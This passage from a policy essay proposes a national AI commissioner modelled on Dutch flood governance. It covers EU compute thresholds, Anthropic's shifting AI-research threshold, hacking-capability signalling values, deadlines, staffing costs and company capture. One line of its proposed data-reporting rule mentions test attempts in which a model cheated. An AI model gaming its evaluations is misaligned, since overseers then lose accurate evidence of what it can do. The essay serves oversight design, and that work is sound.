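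EU law applies the same threshold to every company. A general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train counts as a potential systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. A company can estimate the number of calculations before training starts, and the model's behaviour cannot affect it. By the criteria of Raso and colleagues, this measure is highly observable but becomes less relevant every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, then after two years a model could match one trained at the threshold with only a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not flag it. Crossing the threshold only brings extra duties, such as testing and reporting incidents, so it works as a signalling value without an accompanying limit.

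The American executive order instead directs federal agencies to develop a classified test that determines which models count as "covered frontier models". This improves on the companies' own policies, in which they set the thresholds themselves, but neither the public nor most legislators can check a secret threshold or notice when it changes.

### Deciding what counts as failure

The tipping-point method carries over best where people can agree on an objective. For example, the objective could be that a hospital can keep working when a small group with ordinary skills uses AI to attack its network. The indicator could be the share of simulated attacks that succeed against a copy of a typical hospital network, with a limit of 5%.

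Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of attacks succeed today and that the share doubles every four months. It reaches 5% after log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings, a little over nine months. If hospitals then fix enough known weaknesses to halve the success rate, they gain four months. Better security is therefore a quick way to gain time, like raising the closing level of the Maeslant barrier. But to keep up, hospitals would have to halve the success rate again every four months, which most could not do for long. Unlike a list of dangerous capabilities, this calculation gives a regulator a date by which defence alone stops being enough.

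Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons already start from the harm. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such weapons. The company's threshold for automated AI research is harder to use because it starts from a rate of progress. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.

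METR's best guess is that Anthropic's pace doubled within a year, mostly because of AI. Read casually, that meets the second condition. Anthropic could fairly answer that the pace a year earlier is the wrong baseline, or that METR's range starts at 1.3. The problem is that Anthropic itself decides which reading is right.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold's definition repeatedly. The February 2026 rewrite merged two earlier thresholds into one, and revisions followed in April and July. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress stays constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant rate isn't runaway. This may well be correct, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the threshold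 still has the same problem as the vague Dutch freshwater goal. The policy mentions that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible, but it doesn't define any.

### Experts and fixed dates

The EU has already created something like a Signal Group. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. The panel has a legal basis, which the Dutch group lacks, but its access to data is weaker. The Dutch experts come from institutes that measure the rivers and the sea themselves, while an AI expert at a university mostly sees what companies publish.

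The experts' independence is also harder to arrange. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and it rules out teams whose income depends entirely on AI companies. A public panel could adopt these rules with few changes, but many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for AI companies and own shares in them.

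In the Dutch system, a signal may have to wait years for the next scheduled review. AI has the opposite problem, because companies can revise their policies at any time. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible in a field that changes this fast, and the company keeps a public log of what it changed and why, which is better than what many governments do. But it could also revise a threshold when one of its models is about to cross it.

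The fixed date of the Dutch review should carry over to frontier AI. Officials would review all thresholds every year, and could tighten them at any time but relax them only at the review. This would remove the temptation to relax them between reviews. The drawback is that an overly strict threshold could stay in force for up to a year, and a delay that long is expensive in this industry.

### A sketch of an AI commissioner

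A national parliament could pass a law creating an office that combines these features. The office could cover hacking first, because that is the hazard with the best tests.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Appointment | One five-year term, not renewable. The cabinet nominates a candidate and two-thirds of parliament must approve. |
| Dismissal | Only for misconduct or incapacity, with published reasons and parliament's consent |
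| Other interests | No shares in an AI company, and no job at one for two years before or after |
| Data | Every three months, large developers submit test results for their best model, released or not, including attempts in which it cheated. The commissioner's staff can test the model themselves. |
| Publication | Companies may point out trade secrets but cannot approve or block conclusions |
| Money | A levy on training compute, with a minimum amount in the law that rises with prices |
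| Reports | Every three months, and after every signal |
| Signalling value | A model completes hacking tasks that take an expert 8 hours in four out of five attempts |
| Limit | The same success rate on tasks that take an expert 40 hours |
| Review | Every September, with no relaxing of values in between |

The 40 hours are an arbitrary choice, roughly a working week. The signalling value of 8 hours is calculated from it with the formula for triggers, assuming a doubling time of 4 months, a lead time of 6 months and tests every 3 months. Monthly tests would raise the signalling value to about 12 hours but triple the work.

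When a model reaches the signalling value, everyone involved has a deadline:

1. The company reports the result within 3 days.
2. The commissioner publishes advice within the next 10 days, naming the safeguards the model needs.
3. The minister accepts or rejects each recommendation within the next 30 days. If the minister does not answer, the advice takes effect for 90 days.
4. The company puts the safeguards in place within 120 days of the minister's answer or of the advice taking effect.

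That adds up to 163 days, just under the six months in the formula. Once the limit is reached, the company has to withhold the hacking functions immediately. The minister then has 14 days to confirm or lift the restriction, which stays in place if the minister does nothing.

The third step departs most from the Dutch model, in which the advice binds nobody. Here, the advice becomes binding unless a minister publicly rejects it, so elected politicians still have the last word. It binds for only 90 days, but the company has 120 days to put the safeguards in place, so the commissioner would have to renew the advice once to keep the safeguards compulsory until that deadline. The renewal gives the minister a second chance to object.

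The sketch has practical weaknesses too. AISI's hacking suite has no task long enough to measure the limit, and it has only six tasks of 8 hours or more, so a single success or failure moves the score at the signalling value by 17 percentage points. OpenAI already puts a model at its own Critical level, so the best models of late 2026 may be past the signalling value when the law takes effect. The Netherlands had the same problem with its dikes in 2017 and gave their owners more than thirty years to comply, but an AI law could allow a few months at most.

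### Capture by the companies

AI companies will know more about their models than any commissioner, and over time they could shape what the office considers reasonable. The Dutch evaluators gave a similar warning about the "water community", where the worst result is usually a delayed dike. AI companies also have a great deal of money at stake.

The ban on holding shares and on moving between the office and the companies helps, as does the rule that companies cannot approve conclusions, a right OpenAI had over METR's report. Who picks the investigator also matters. Axios reported that Anthropic arranged for METR to carry out an independent review after the incidents of summer 2026. METR is a sensible choice, but a commissioner could investigate without the company's invitation.

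Lobbyists would probably concentrate on the threshold values. Even if the commissioner reports test results honestly, a limit of 40 hours could rise to 80 at the September review, with a credible technical argument for each change. The best protection is to publish the analysis behind every change so that outsiders can check it, as the Dutch ministry did with Deltares' calculations for the islands. This does not help much if nobody outside the companies has the data needed to check it.

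### Too few people

Kuijken started with a staff of fifteen, which was enough because public institutes and water boards already did the measuring. An AI commissioner's office would have to do much of the measuring itself. METR needed 11 weeks to examine one company. Examining five companies every quarter would mean 20 examinations a year. At METR's pace, a team working 44 weeks a year can do four, so the office would need five teams. With six people in each, that is 30 investigators, or about 60 staff including people to build tests, write reports and defend decisions in court.

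At an assumed €250,000 per person, the staff would cost €15 million a year. Spending the same amount on computing power would bring the office's cost to €30 million, less than the roughly €40 million the Delta Fund spends on studies. The money is manageable, but the people are much harder to find. Blom told the House that a small group of researchers forms the core of the industry, and that they are increasingly moving to cities such as San Francisco, London and Paris. The two-year ban on working for AI companies, which protects the office against capture, rules out many of the remaining candidates.

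An examination that takes 11 weeks fills nearly the whole quarter, so its findings would be almost three months old when published. Permanent teams that each follow one company would be faster because they wouldn't have to start again every time, but they would also be the most likely to grow close to the company. Swapping teams between companies once a year would be a reasonable compromise.

### Companies based elsewhere

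A commissioner in Washington or Sacramento could enforce these rules on the leading American companies, but a Dutch commissioner could only ask the European Commission to act, because the AI Act gives the Commission the power to supervise general-purpose models. National governments mainly supervise the use of AI, and even that takes time to organise. In September 2025 the Dutch cabinet had yet to give the Tweede Kamer its decision on how to organise this supervision, and it then had to consult the public on the necessary law.

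The EU can make access to its market conditional on compliance, and Dassen wants to exclude companies that persistently ignore European AI law. This threat is strong against a company that earns a lot in Europe, but weaker against one that can develop a model in the United States, use it internally and never sell it in Europe. Blom puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5%, so most training happens outside Europe's reach.

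The Netherlands has an unusual advantage in ASML, which makes machines that chip manufacturers depend on. Dassen proposes working with companies such as ASML to build a verification mechanism into AI chips, so that inspectors could check where and how the chips are working. If it worked, it would also reduce the pressure of competition, since companies are more likely to accept a limit when they can see that their rivals keep to it. But the mechanism doesn't exist yet, and Dassen asks only for talks about developing one.

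A small country would get the most from a commissioner who concentrates on defence. The commissioner would receive the EU's reports, test models that are already on the market and tell hospitals, banks and water boards how much time they have to prepare. This work would be useful, but it would give the commissioner no control over how fast the danger grows.

### A government that declines to act

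Governments have already had the chance to adopt much milder rules. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised Britain "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two years later, Ritchie was still urging the party to deliver it in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. In the Netherlands, Dassen counted about 25 motions on AI a year on average, roughly half a percent of all motions in the House, and found two mentions of AI in the coalition agreement, compared with 31 of asylum. These counts are crude, but they suggest that few members would defend an AI commissioner whom the cabinet wanted to ignore.

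The default in the third step helps if a minister hesitates, is too busy, or would like the problem to go away, but it does little if the minister is firmly opposed. An opposed minister can reject every recommendation within 30 days, and a government with a majority can repeal the law. The minister would at least have to sign each rejection, which would give journalists and members of parliament a dated document to cite if an attack follows.

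The default is also the part that parliament is least likely to adopt. The Dutch found it easier to agree on the parts of their programme that restrict nobody. With AI, a parliament could likewise start with the data duty, the quarterly report and the required reply. It would then have a commissioner who can warn early and in public, but it would still need a majority for the power to stop a release, probably with the companies lobbying against it.
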